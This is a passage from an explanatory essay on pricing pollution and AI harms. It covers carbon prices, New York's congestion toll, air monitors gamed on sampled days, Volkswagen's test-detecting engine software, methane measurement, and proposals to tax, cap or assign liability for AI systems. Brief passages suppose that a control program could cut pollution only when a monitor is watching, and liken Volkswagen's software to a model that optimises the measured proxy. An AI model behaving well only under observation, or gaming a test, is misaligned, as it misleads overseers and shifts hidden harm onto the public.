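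An older review, by Green (2021), found only 37 studies, mostly in Europe, that measured actual effects on emissions. It put the reductions at generally 0% to 2% a year. The two reviews' findings are closer than they seem, because a reduction of 1% a year adds up to almost 10% over a decade.

Many such studies compare firms or regions that pay the price with similar ones that don't, which can exaggerate the effect if production moves between them. Suppose two plants each emit 100 tonnes. A carbon price on one reduces its emissions to 90 tonnes, but half of the lost production moves to the other, which now emits 105. The comparison shows a gap of 15 tonnes, although total emissions fell by only 5. In 2022 Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues looked for such shifts within multinational companies covered by the European Union's permit market and found no evidence of them. But prices were low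 for most of the period they studied, and many firms received free permits, so production might still move if the price were high.

The evidence covers some schemes far better than others. In his doctoral thesis, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt mapped more than 4,000 evaluations of carbon pricing, most of them about the same few schemes. More than 50 schemes have no scientific evaluation of their effect on emissions, according to *Carbon pricing works, major meta-study finds* (2024). The review doesn't cover the recent large rises in price, and it lists how emissions respond to the price level as a research gap. The studies therefore show that introducing a carbon price usually reduces emissions, but they provide much less evidence about the effect of doubling the price.

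### New York's congestion charge

Since 5 January 2025, most drivers have paid $9 at peak times to enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street, though the main highways along the rivers are exempt. The toll system records that a car has entered the zone but not how much it delays others, so a driver who parks immediately pays the same as one who circles for an hour. In the two-road example, by contrast, the ideal toll equalled the delay each driver caused. The state had planned to charge $15 but cut this to $9 before the scheme began. The rate had to raise enough revenue to support $15 billion of investment in public transport, and it wasn't an estimate of delay.

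*ICYMI* (2026), a statement from the MTA, the transport authority that runs the scheme, reports that traffic entering the zone fell by 11%, or 27 million vehicles, in the first year. *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, by Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, uses Google Maps data to compare New York with a weighted mix of other American cities, and finds that speeds inside the zone rose by about 10%.

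Cook and colleagues found that roads across the metropolitan area became faster after the toll began, although many people had feared that it would push traffic into other neighbourhoods. Streetsblog NYC's *Congestion Pricing Is Cutting Traffic Jams In New York AND New Jersey* (2025) reports that the Regional Plan Association, a research group, also found no diversion of traffic outside the zone and found time savings in New Jersey. A likely reason is that cars bound for Manhattan use roads outside the zone first, so a cancelled trip frees space on all of them. Cook and colleagues conclude that the welfare gains come from untolled trips. Drivers on those trips save time without paying the $9 that tolled drivers pay for their faster trip.

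The evidence on air quality conflicts. The MTA's statement also says that pollution in the zone fell by 22%, a figure from a Cornell University study. It compares the average daily peak in fine particles over the first six months with a projection of what it would have been without the toll, according to NYLCV's *One Year In, Congestion Pricing is Winning*. Smart Cities Dive reports that the estimated reduction grew from 0.8 micrograms per cubic metre in the first week to 4.9 in the twentieth. But the MTA's own evaluation found "no significant change" in pollution around the wider region, according to CiTTi Magazine.

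The fullest study so far, the NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026), covers a whole year and accounts for weather and seasonal trends. It found no significant effect on air quality in the zone. It also found none near the major roads outside the zone, where residents had worried about extra lorries, except that one pollutant beside the Brooklyn–Queens Expressway improved less than expected. The department tested four pollutants at several of these roadside sites, so one such result could easily be due to chance.

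Traffic's share of emissions also suggests a small effect. Traffic produces about 14% of the city's fine-particle emissions, so 11% less traffic would cut them by about 1.5%, and removing every vehicle would cut them by only 14%. Traffic's share is probably higher on busy streets, and a daily peak can fall by more than the average, but a 22% reduction is still hard to explain.

The department's method could understate a real improvement in air quality. The department used one site, on the Van Wyck Expressway in Queens, to estimate what would have happened without the toll. But the toll may have reduced traffic there too, since roads became faster across the region, and that would have made the comparison site cleaner. Cook and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing New York with other cities, and they also found little effect on air quality. The toll seems to have reduced delay, the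 harm it was designed to address, but to have done little about soot.

### Monitors that run one day in six

Many American air monitors collect particles on a filter that a technician has to fetch. An official estimate from 1993 put the annual cost at about $41,000 for a monitor that runs every day and $21,000 for one that runs every sixth day. The EPA let roughly 600 sites use the cheaper schedule, which saved about $12 million a year, and published the sampling dates in advance. If a county fails the federal standard, its factories face stricter rules and it can lose federal highway money, but it doesn't pay a charge per ton.

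Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare pollution on the other five days. The satellite measures how much particles in the air dim the sunlight at about 10:30 each morning. From 2001 to 2013, the air around these monitors contained 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. The monitoring schedule is the likely cause, because the weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle.

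Three further checks support this. Zou found no gap at sites that monitor every day, and none around monitors that follow the same calendar but measure pollutants with no legal limit. A gap of about 2.1% at 490 other sites disappeared after those sites closed.

The gap exceeded 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual standard, and was close to zero when the air had been clean. If a gap that large lasted, the air around a monitor that recorded 14.5 micrograms would average about 15.3, above the limit of 15 that applied then.

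After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days it used to run and barely changed on other days. This suggests that someone had been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than shifting it to other days. Local governments may have helped. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue public warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether monitors tend to stop working on days when the local government expects bad air, and found clusters of monitors that did so in at least 14 metropolitan areas.

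The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) repeated the comparison with newer data and found a different pattern. At sites that run every third day, where Zou had found no significant gap, pollution was about 9% higher on unmonitored days. The result for sites that run every sixth day was inconclusive. The report's percentages are less reliable than Zou's because its main calculation kept wildfires in the data and didn't adjust separately for the season. EPA said its own analyses didn't support the findings, but it didn't share those analyses. It had already stopped publishing the calendar in December 2024.

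The watchdog also describes a company in Texas that received readings from a nearby public monitor every five minutes. The company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions so that the monitor would detect less. A control program given the same data and instructed to keep the reading low could do this without anyone at the company thinking of it.

### Volkswagen's engine software

A diesel car's software controls how the engine burns fuel and how much nitrogen oxide the emissions equipment removes. Removing more takes extra fuel or uses up a fluid that somebody has to refill. American law limited these emissions to 0.07 grams per mile, and regulators checked them in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds.

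Volkswagen sold about 480,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2015, with software that recognised emissions tests from signals such as steering wheel position and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University used portable meters to measure cars' emissions on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests. The EPA later reported emissions of up to 40 times the limit.

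Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the American cars had released 36.7 million kilograms of extra nitrogen oxides, which would cause about 59 early deaths (95% range 10 to 150) and cost society $450 million. That implies about $12 of harm per kilogram. A car that emits 35 times the legal limit and travels 12,000 miles a year releases 29 kilograms and does about $360 of harm, compared with $10 for a car that just meets the limit. Guillaume Chossière and colleagues later attributed about 1,200 early deaths across Europe to the 2.6 million affected cars sold in Germany.

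Those figures come from damage models. Diane Alexander and Hannes Schwandt instead used American health records to compare places that happened to have more or fewer of the cheating cars. Where the cars raised exhaust pollution by 10%, the rate of low birth weight rose by 1.9% and acute asthma attacks among children rose by 8%.

Volkswagen's engineers programmed this behaviour to pass the test, so the software was directly aligned with the company but not with society. Although the software did not learn the behaviour itself, the result matches Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Emissions on the road were the omitted attribute, and the company saved fuel and fluid by letting them rise.

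A tax per gram would not have prevented this if the government had measured emissions on the rollers, because the tax would have been based on what each car emitted during the test. The remedy was better measurement, and the European Union began to require road tests with portable meters in 2017.

### Methane that inventories miss

Methane leaks from wells, tanks and pipelines. Official inventories often estimate these leaks by counting the equipment and multiplying by a typical leak rate, which works badly when a few sites leak far more than the rest. If 99 wells each leak 1 kilogram an hour and one leaks 200, the true total is 299 kilograms an hour. An inspector who visits ten of these wells at random has a 90% chance of missing the large leak, and would then estimate a total of 100.

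Aircraft can cover many more sites. In 2024 Evan Sherwin and colleagues reported almost a million measurements of oil and gas sites in six American regions. About 3% of the gas produced there was escaping, roughly three times the government's national estimate. The figure for individual surveys ranged from 0.75% to 9.6%.

Surveys from the air can also miss much of the methane. In 2025 James Williams and colleagues combined more sensitive measurements and estimated that 70% of the methane from American oil and gas production came from sites that leak less than 100 kilograms an hour. Many satellites can't detect leaks that small, so a regulator who charged only for the plumes that satellites detect would not charge for most of the methane. A regulator who relied on typical leak rates would miss the largest plumes.

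The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's energy sector emits about 80% more methane than countries report to the United Nations. Finding a leak doesn't necessarily lead anyone to fix it. The UN Environment Programme, which alerts governments and companies when satellites detect a large plume, said in October 2025 that they had responded to 12% of its alerts, up from 1% a year earlier.

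The United States came close to testing a methane charge. A 2022 law set a charge of $900 per tonne, rising to $1,500, on part of the methane from large oil and gas facilities. In 2025 Congress postponed the charge until 2034, before any company had paid it. The charge would have applied to the emissions companies reported. If a company used a typical leak rate in its report, repairing an unusually large leak would not have lowered its bill.

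### The rate or the meter

Governments mostly chose these rates for reasons other than matching the harm, so the charges' success can't have depended on getting the rate exactly right. Sweden's charge was part of a plan to cut national emissions of nitrogen oxides by 30%. New York's toll reflects a revenue target and a political compromise. Most of the carbon prices in the review were low, and many were well below EPA's damage estimate of $190 a tonne. The charges' success fits the earlier result that, under simple assumptions, any tax below twice the right rate is better than none.

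The effect of the price is harder to separate from the effect of the meter, because governments usually introduce them together. France began charging for nitrogen oxides in 1990, at about 1% of the Swedish rate and without requiring continuous meters, and researchers found no measurable effect. Either the low rate or the lack of a metering requirement could explain this.

The Swedish records suggest that the meter and the charge both mattered. About a third of the early emission reductions cost little or nothing, and came from engineers who adjusted the furnace while watching the meter. At the energy companies, the emissions level that a plant could reach at no cost fell from 557 kilograms per GWh in 1991 to about 300 in 1996. The engineers needed the meter to find these reductions, but would have had less reason to look for them without the charge. The rest of the reductions cost money,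 and a meter alone gives a plant no reason to spend it.

According to IEA's *Nitrogen Oxides (NOx) Charge*, Sweden raised the rate to 50 kronor in 2008. By then the meters had been running for years. *Emission efficiency and the Swedish charge and refund system for nitrogen oxides*, a master's thesis, associates the increase with a further fall in emissions per unit of energy. This suggests that the price had an effect beyond that of measurement, but emissions were already falling by about 3% a year before the increase.

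The evidence from a trial in the Indian city of Surat is much clearer. Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator and about 300 factories, all of which had continuous meters for particle pollution. They assigned roughly half at random to a market in which factories had to hold a permit for every kilogram they emitted. The rest stayed under the existing rules, under which they could be penalized for exceeding a maximum concentration. Factories in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than the others, according to results published in 2025.

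Both groups had meters, so the meters can't explain the difference. The market also didn't depend on an exact estimate of the harm, because the regulator set a cap and let trading determine the price. Greenstone and colleagues calculated that the health benefits were at least 25 times the factories' costs, so the cap was very probably better than no cap. Whether a tighter cap would have been better still depends on the harm from the last kilogram emitted under the cap, which the meters don't measure.

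## Policy models and proposals: charging the operators of AI systems

Sweden could charge power plants for nitrogen oxides because meters in the chimneys measured the emissions. When a company releases a new AI system, it may be unclear whether the system will cause harm, and the company and the government may disagree about how likely that is. The government can charge in advance for the harm it expects, or wait and charge for the harm that occurs.

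### Taxing a harm that may not happen

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, compare the two kinds of charge in a mathematical model. A single developer chooses how far a new algorithm departs from existing ones and sells it to some or all of N households over two periods. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its effects are less certain. Let ϕ be the gap between what the algorithm does and what people want. It can go in either direction and averages zero, but the harm is its square, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. For each user of an algorithm with novelty ℓ, every person expects to lose

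E(ϕ²) = σ²(ℓ),

which is the variance of the gap. More uncertainty therefore means more expected harm, by assumption.

Suppose each of 1,000 households would pay $100 for a licence. The developer earns $100 from each extra user and counts only his own share of the harm. The harm to society includes 1,001 shares, one for each household and one for the developer. The table compares the developer's choice with the best choice for society when everyone agrees about the risk.

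| Expected harm to each person, per user | Developer's choice | Best choice for society |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 cents | Release to everyone | Release to everyone |
| 10 cents to $100 | Release to everyone | Test on a few people |
| More than $100 | Test on a few people | Test on a few people |

A ban on only the most dangerous algorithms would not address the cases in the middle row, where the developer's interests conflict with society's. Testing can also justify more novelty. In a numerical example from the paper, the developer chooses a novelty of 0.6 and releases the algorithm immediately. The best level for society is 0.16 without a test and 10.7 with one. The test reveals harm nine times in ten, but society can then drop the algorithm.

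To compare the taxes, suppose all 1,000 households would buy the algorithm, and there is a 10% chance that it costs each of them $2,000. The expected harm is $200,000, twice the sales revenue, so the developer shouldn't release it untested. The next table leaves out the developer's small share of the harm.

| Charge | Expected payment | Expected profit from release |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 |
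| Actual harm, paid afterwards | $200,000 | −$100,000 |
| Actual harm, but never more than revenue | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Expected harm, paid in advance | $200,000 | −$100,000 |

Without a limit on what the developer can owe, either charge stops the release. If he can never owe more than his revenue, the later charge no longer stops it, because he ignores any damage above that amount. The advance charge still does, because it takes all his revenue and leaves him with only his share of the harm.

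A different problem arises when the regulator and the developer disagree about the risk. Suppose the regulator puts the chance of harm at 10% and the developer puts it at 1%. Even with unlimited liability, the developer expects to pay only $20,000 afterwards, and so releases the algorithm. The regulator could charge optimistic developers more, but then they would pretend to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that Pigouvian taxes are unworkable for AI.

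That seems too strong for a charge in advance. The regulator sets this charge from its own estimate of the harm, so the developer's optimism affects only how he values his own share, which he puts at $20 instead of $200. The $180 difference is less than 0.1% of the charge. For a charge afterwards, the surcharge has to cover all 1,001 shares, or about $180,000, although the paper's printed formula includes only one.

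An advance charge would also be hard to enforce, because in nine cases out of ten the developer pays $200,000 for harm that never happens. The developer and the regulator may disagree about what a future test will show, which distorts the developer's choice of what to build. If users overlook harm to themselves, such as compulsive use, the charge has to cover that too.

Guerreiro and colleagues prefer a system like the one for medicines, in which a regulator can require a test and then approve or reject the product. This leads to the right decision about any algorithm that already exists. But under the paper's conditions, developers build algorithms that are too risky, because they bear almost none of the harm from the algorithms that are approved. The regulator could threaten to reject anything riskier than the ideal, but the threat isn't credible, because once a developer has built a product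 that does more good than harm, approving it is better than banning it.

Approval relies on the same estimate of expected harm as an advance tax, but the estimate can be rougher. In the example, the regulator only has to know that the harm exceeds $100,000. The regulator also needs experts who can run the tests, but in a count of large models that the paper cites, industry alone built 71 and governments built two.

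Two of the model's assumptions favour testing. The first is that a test on a few people reveals as much as a full release, although an appendix relaxes this. The second is that withdrawing an algorithm ends the harm, which would not be true of one that anyone can download and keep. Studies that the paper reviews reach different conclusions about when to adopt. Gans (2024) argues for faster adoption when use reveals the harms and adoption is reversible, while Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) find a reason to wait if people will learn about a possible disaster anyway.

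### Finding something to tax

A tax also needs a measurable quantity. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) match harms from AI to quantities that governments could tax.

| Harm | Possible thing to tax | What the quantity leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution from power plants | Electricity use | Whether the power is clean |
| Water shortages | Water use | How scarce water is locally |
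| Grid capacity that goes unused | Reserved capacity | Pollution from the power used |
| Lost jobs and payroll taxes | Sales of AI services | Whether AI replaces or assists workers |
| Unpaid use of creative work | Human-made training data | The loss to each creator |
| Misuse of powerful models | Unusually high profits | Whether a model is safe |

Electricity, water, tokens and computing are all proxies for the harm. Electricity and water are easy to measure because utilities already meter them. A tax on tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, would cover the sale of AI services but not the training of models. A tax on purchases of computing would cover both, but a company that owns its data centres could avoid it. The government could close that gap by charging per unit for all computing, including a company's internal use.

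A tax on high profits raises money but doesn't give a company a reason to make its models safer, since it taxes profit from dangerous and safe models the same way. Faivre and Cen still see a use for such taxes, because governments also need revenue to compensate people and pay for oversight.

Payroll taxes can encourage employers to replace workers with AI. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and the employer pays a 7.65% payroll tax, for a total of $53,825. An AI service that costs $52,000 is then cheaper for the employer, even though it costs $2,000 more than the wage. If the employer switches, the government also loses the payroll tax. A tax on AI services could offset this advantage, but it would also make AI services that help workers more expensive.

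Any tax limited to AI needs a definition of AI. Faivre and Cen ask, for example, whether the electricity used by a search engine counts if the results later help train a model. A government could avoid the question by taxing all data centres, or it could tax companies that market themselves as selling AI.

Faivre and Cen doubt that taxes suit privacy loss or discrimination. These harms are hard to measure, but their main objection is that a tax permits the violation at a price. Suppose a bank's lending program rejects some applicants because of their race, and preventing each such rejection would cost $600. If the tax is $500, the bank saves money by paying it and continuing to discriminate. For smoke that does $500 of harm, this would be efficient, but a law against discrimination isn't meant to permit the cases that are expensive to prevent. Faivre and Cen add that a person's loss can so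 far exceed any feasible payment that a tax would trivialise it. A ban backed by fines avoids the first problem, because the bank must stop discriminating as well as pay.

### A cap that grows with computing

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable allowances for the energy that companies use to run finished models. The scheme exempts training, because they fear that a cap on it would hold back research. Companies would get their allowances free, so that they have less reason to move abroad, according to the formula

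allowances = operations × benchmark energy per operation × adjustment factor.

An operation is one step of arithmetic. A company that uses less energy per operation than the benchmark can sell its spare allowances.

Bornstein and Bedi offer a proof that companies would compute less under the scheme. Without it, a company chooses the number of operations x to maximise −x⁻ᵏ − ax, where x⁻ᵏ is the loss from poor performance, k sets how fast that loss shrinks as x grows, and a is the cost of an operation. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If allowances trade at a price of b per operation, the best choice falls to x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)). For example, if k is 1, a is 0.01 and b is 0.03, x falls from 10 to 5.

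The proof treats a company's allowances as a fixed number, but under the proposed formula they rise with its operations. With an adjustment factor of 1, a company at the benchmark gets exactly enough new allowances to cover each extra operation, so it stays at 10 units. A company that uses 20% less energy than the benchmark earns a surplus on each operation and expands to 20 units. Basing allowances on output in past years would delay this effect but not eliminate it.

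The scheme would still reward companies for using less energy per operation, much as Sweden's refund rewards plants for emitting less per unit of energy, but it wouldn't cap total energy use. Sweden bases its refund on useful heat and power, whereas a company could earn AI allowances by performing operations that nobody needs.

### Pollution from data centres

Damage from data centres' electricity use is the easiest of these harms to estimate. In *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, Muller (2026) started with the power ratings of about 2,800 data centres operating in 2025. He assumed that they ran at 55% of capacity and multiplied their electricity use by the average emissions per MWh in each region. He then used a damage model to estimate deaths from the local air pollution, and valued each death at about $10 million and each ton of carbon dioxide at $190.

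By this method, the data centres used 251 million MWh, or 5% to 6% of American electricity, and caused $24.6 billion of damage. Local air pollution caused $4.6 billion of this through harm to health, and the other $20 billion was climate damage, so the total depends heavily on the value assigned to carbon. At $50 a ton, the total falls to $9.9 billion. The $24.6 billion estimate would rise to $33.6 billion if the data centres ran at 75% of capacity.

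Dividing Muller's figures by electricity use gives the damage per MWh.

| State | Climate damage per MWh | Health damage per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | $58 | $8 |
| Arizona | $73 | $7 |
| Texas | $76 | $13 |
| Virginia | $74 | $19 |
| Ohio | $99 | $31 |
| Iowa | $111 | $41 |
| All states | $80 | $18 |

A national tax at the average of $98 would be about 50% too high in Oregon and more than a third too low in Iowa. In 2024, Hebous and Vernon-Lin proposed a lower tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour ($52 per MWh), which is below Muller's estimate for every state in the table. If carbon is valued at $50 a ton, however, the damage in Oregon drops to about $24, and a $52 tax there would probably do more harm than good. Bornstein and Bedi object that such a tax would penalise data centres that run on clean energy. Charging power plants for their emissions would avoid this.

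Muller's average emission rates may not show how much pollution data centres add, for the same reasons that complicate load shifting. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand*, stress that demand this large and steady changes which power plants run. Grid averages also leave out generators at the data centres themselves. According to Harvard Chan School's *Analyzing air pollution health, economic risks from AI data centers*, the operators of many AI data centres are building or planning their own fossil-fuel plants. A tax on electricity bought from utilities would give operators another reason to build them.

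Forecasts of health damage are much higher than Muller's figure for 2025. Masley's *A crash course on US air pollution* describes a December 2024 estimate that health damage could exceed $20 billion a year by 2030. A later version of the estimate changed the date to 2028. Muller estimates that planned data centres would add $20.8 billion of damage a year, including climate damage.

Muller provisionally attributes 15% of the damage from data centres in 2025, or $3.7 billion, to AI, based on a rough estimate of AI's share of electricity use. About a quarter of the damage came from 121 cryptocurrency mines. A tax meant to reduce pollution should cover all data centres, since a MWh from the same grid does the same damage whatever the computer is used for.

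### Higher bills for other customers

Faivre and Cen also count higher electricity bills as an externality. They report that AEP Ohio, a utility, told residential customers to expect bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. But when bills rise because a data centre bids up the price of existing power, the extra money households pay goes to power companies. A Pigouvian tax shouldn't include this transfer, though a government may still want to help poor households.

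The other reason is that customers may have to pay for equipment that a data centre asked for and didn't use. Suppose a data centre reserves 100 MW and the utility spends $10 million a year on the necessary lines. If the data centre uses only 40 MW and pays for only that share, other customers have to pay the remaining $6 million, or $60 a year for each of 100,000 households. Here the higher bills reflect real resources that the utility used because of the data centre.

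Ohio's utilities commission has adopted a tariff that addresses this second problem. Large data centres must pay for at least 85% of the capacity in their contracts for up to 12 years, even if they use less. In the example, the data centre would pay $8.5 million, leaving $15 per household. The rule discourages companies from reserving more than they need. But it isn't a charge for pollution, and once the contract is signed, cutting demand from 80 MW to 70 MW doesn't lower this part of the bill.

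Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. The tax follows pollution more closely than Ohio's tariff does, but it doesn't distinguish clean power from dirty power. Ohio and Utah have also moved to limit incentives for data centres or attach conditions to them.

In Congress, Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund, paid for by technology companies, to support workers, infrastructure and environmental measures. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. A one-time tax could share the gains from AI, but it wouldn't make further energy use or risky releases more expensive.

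### Liability as a charge after the harm

When a court orders a company to pay for the damage it caused, the effect is much the same as a tax on actual harm. The victims usually receive the money, and the court doesn't need to estimate the harm until it has happened. If the company expects to pay in full, it has a reason to prevent even damage that no regulator has thought of.

Before an operator can be charged for a harm, someone must prove what caused it. Suppose one company's maintenance agent, running on a second company's model, tells a third company's control program to open a valve, and solvent flows into a river where fish then die. An investigator would need a record that Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call a "decision–action lineage". It runs from the source data through the system's inferences and decisions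 to the action and its effect, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. Such a record could show which agent gave the order, but not whether the fish would have died anyway in a hot summer or which company could have prevented the spill most cheaply.

If victims can prove their case only one time in four, a company expects to pay a quarter of the harm it does. A standard remedy in the economics of law is to multiply the damages by four. For a harm of $1 million, the company would pay $4 million when it loses. But if it has only $2 million in assets, it can't pay more than that, so its expected payment is $500,000, half of the harm.

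Compulsory insurance could reduce this second problem. In the earlier example, an insurer that agreed with the regulator about the 10% risk would charge at least $200,000 to cover the possible $2 million loss. That is more than the developer's revenue, so he wouldn't release the algorithm. With insurance, the developer pays before any harm occurs rather than after, and the insurer estimates the risk instead of the government doing so. Bornstein and Bedi cite a 2021 proposal by Lior to use insurance in this way for AI. Insurance fails for a disaster too large for any insurer to cover, and insurers have little data for pricing new kinds of harm.

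In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed extra damages for smaller accidents linked to uninsurable catastrophes. Suppose a company's conduct carries a 1% chance of a modest accident and a 0.01% chance of a $100 billion disaster that it could never pay for. The expected loss from the disaster is $10 million. To make the company face that loss, a court would have to add $1 billion to the damages for each modest accident. The proposal requires that the company stay solvent after paying this amount and that the court estimate the 0.01% probability, which people disagree about.

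Even a company that can pay damages and has a clear record may face no lawsuit if each victim loses little. Muller's $4.6 billion of health damage comes to less than $15 a year for each American. The damage consists mainly of early deaths, so a few families lose far more than that, but no doctor can trace a death to a data centre. A charge on metered emissions or electricity suits this kind of harm much better. Liability works better for harms like the solvent in the river, where a few victims each lose a lot.

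Some proposals would reduce liability. Bornstein and Bedi describe a 2025 plan by Ball that would let AI companies have private bodies certify their safety or security. Certified companies would be protected from lawsuits over misuse of their products, which would weaken their incentive to prevent harms that the certifiers hadn't considered.

### When benefits to others are unpriced too

A charge for harm can deter useful work if the benefits to outsiders remain unpriced. Suppose an AI research tool earns its owner $10 per job and costs $8 per job to run. Each job also does $3 of harm and gives outsiders $4 worth of knowledge. Society gains $3 from each job, but with a $3 tax, the owner loses $1 on each job and shuts the tool down.

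The government could keep the tax and subsidise the knowledge by $4 per job. The owner would then earn $3 per job, the same as society's gain. Removing the tax would also keep the tool running, but the owner would have no reason to make it cleaner. The tax stops useful work in this example only if the harm is expensive to avoid. If better equipment costing $1 per job could eliminate the harm, a taxed owner would buy it and earn $1 per job even without a subsidy.

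Setting a subsidy is difficult because it requires measuring the benefit. Muller compares the $3.7 billion of damage from AI with its possible contribution to the economy, and finds that if AI raised national output by 0.5%, the damage would equal 2.4% of the gain. But AI companies and their customers keep much of that gain and already take it into account, so that part isn't a benefit to outsiders. The comparison also concerns AI's total effect, whereas a tax affects whether a company goes ahead with its least valuable uses.

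Faivre and Cen warn that a tax could also slow investment or drive companies elsewhere. If Oregon alone taxed data centres and a company moved a million MWh of computing to Iowa, the damage from that computing would rise from $66 million to $152 million at Muller's average rates. A national tax would remove the incentive to move between states, but not the incentive to move abroad.
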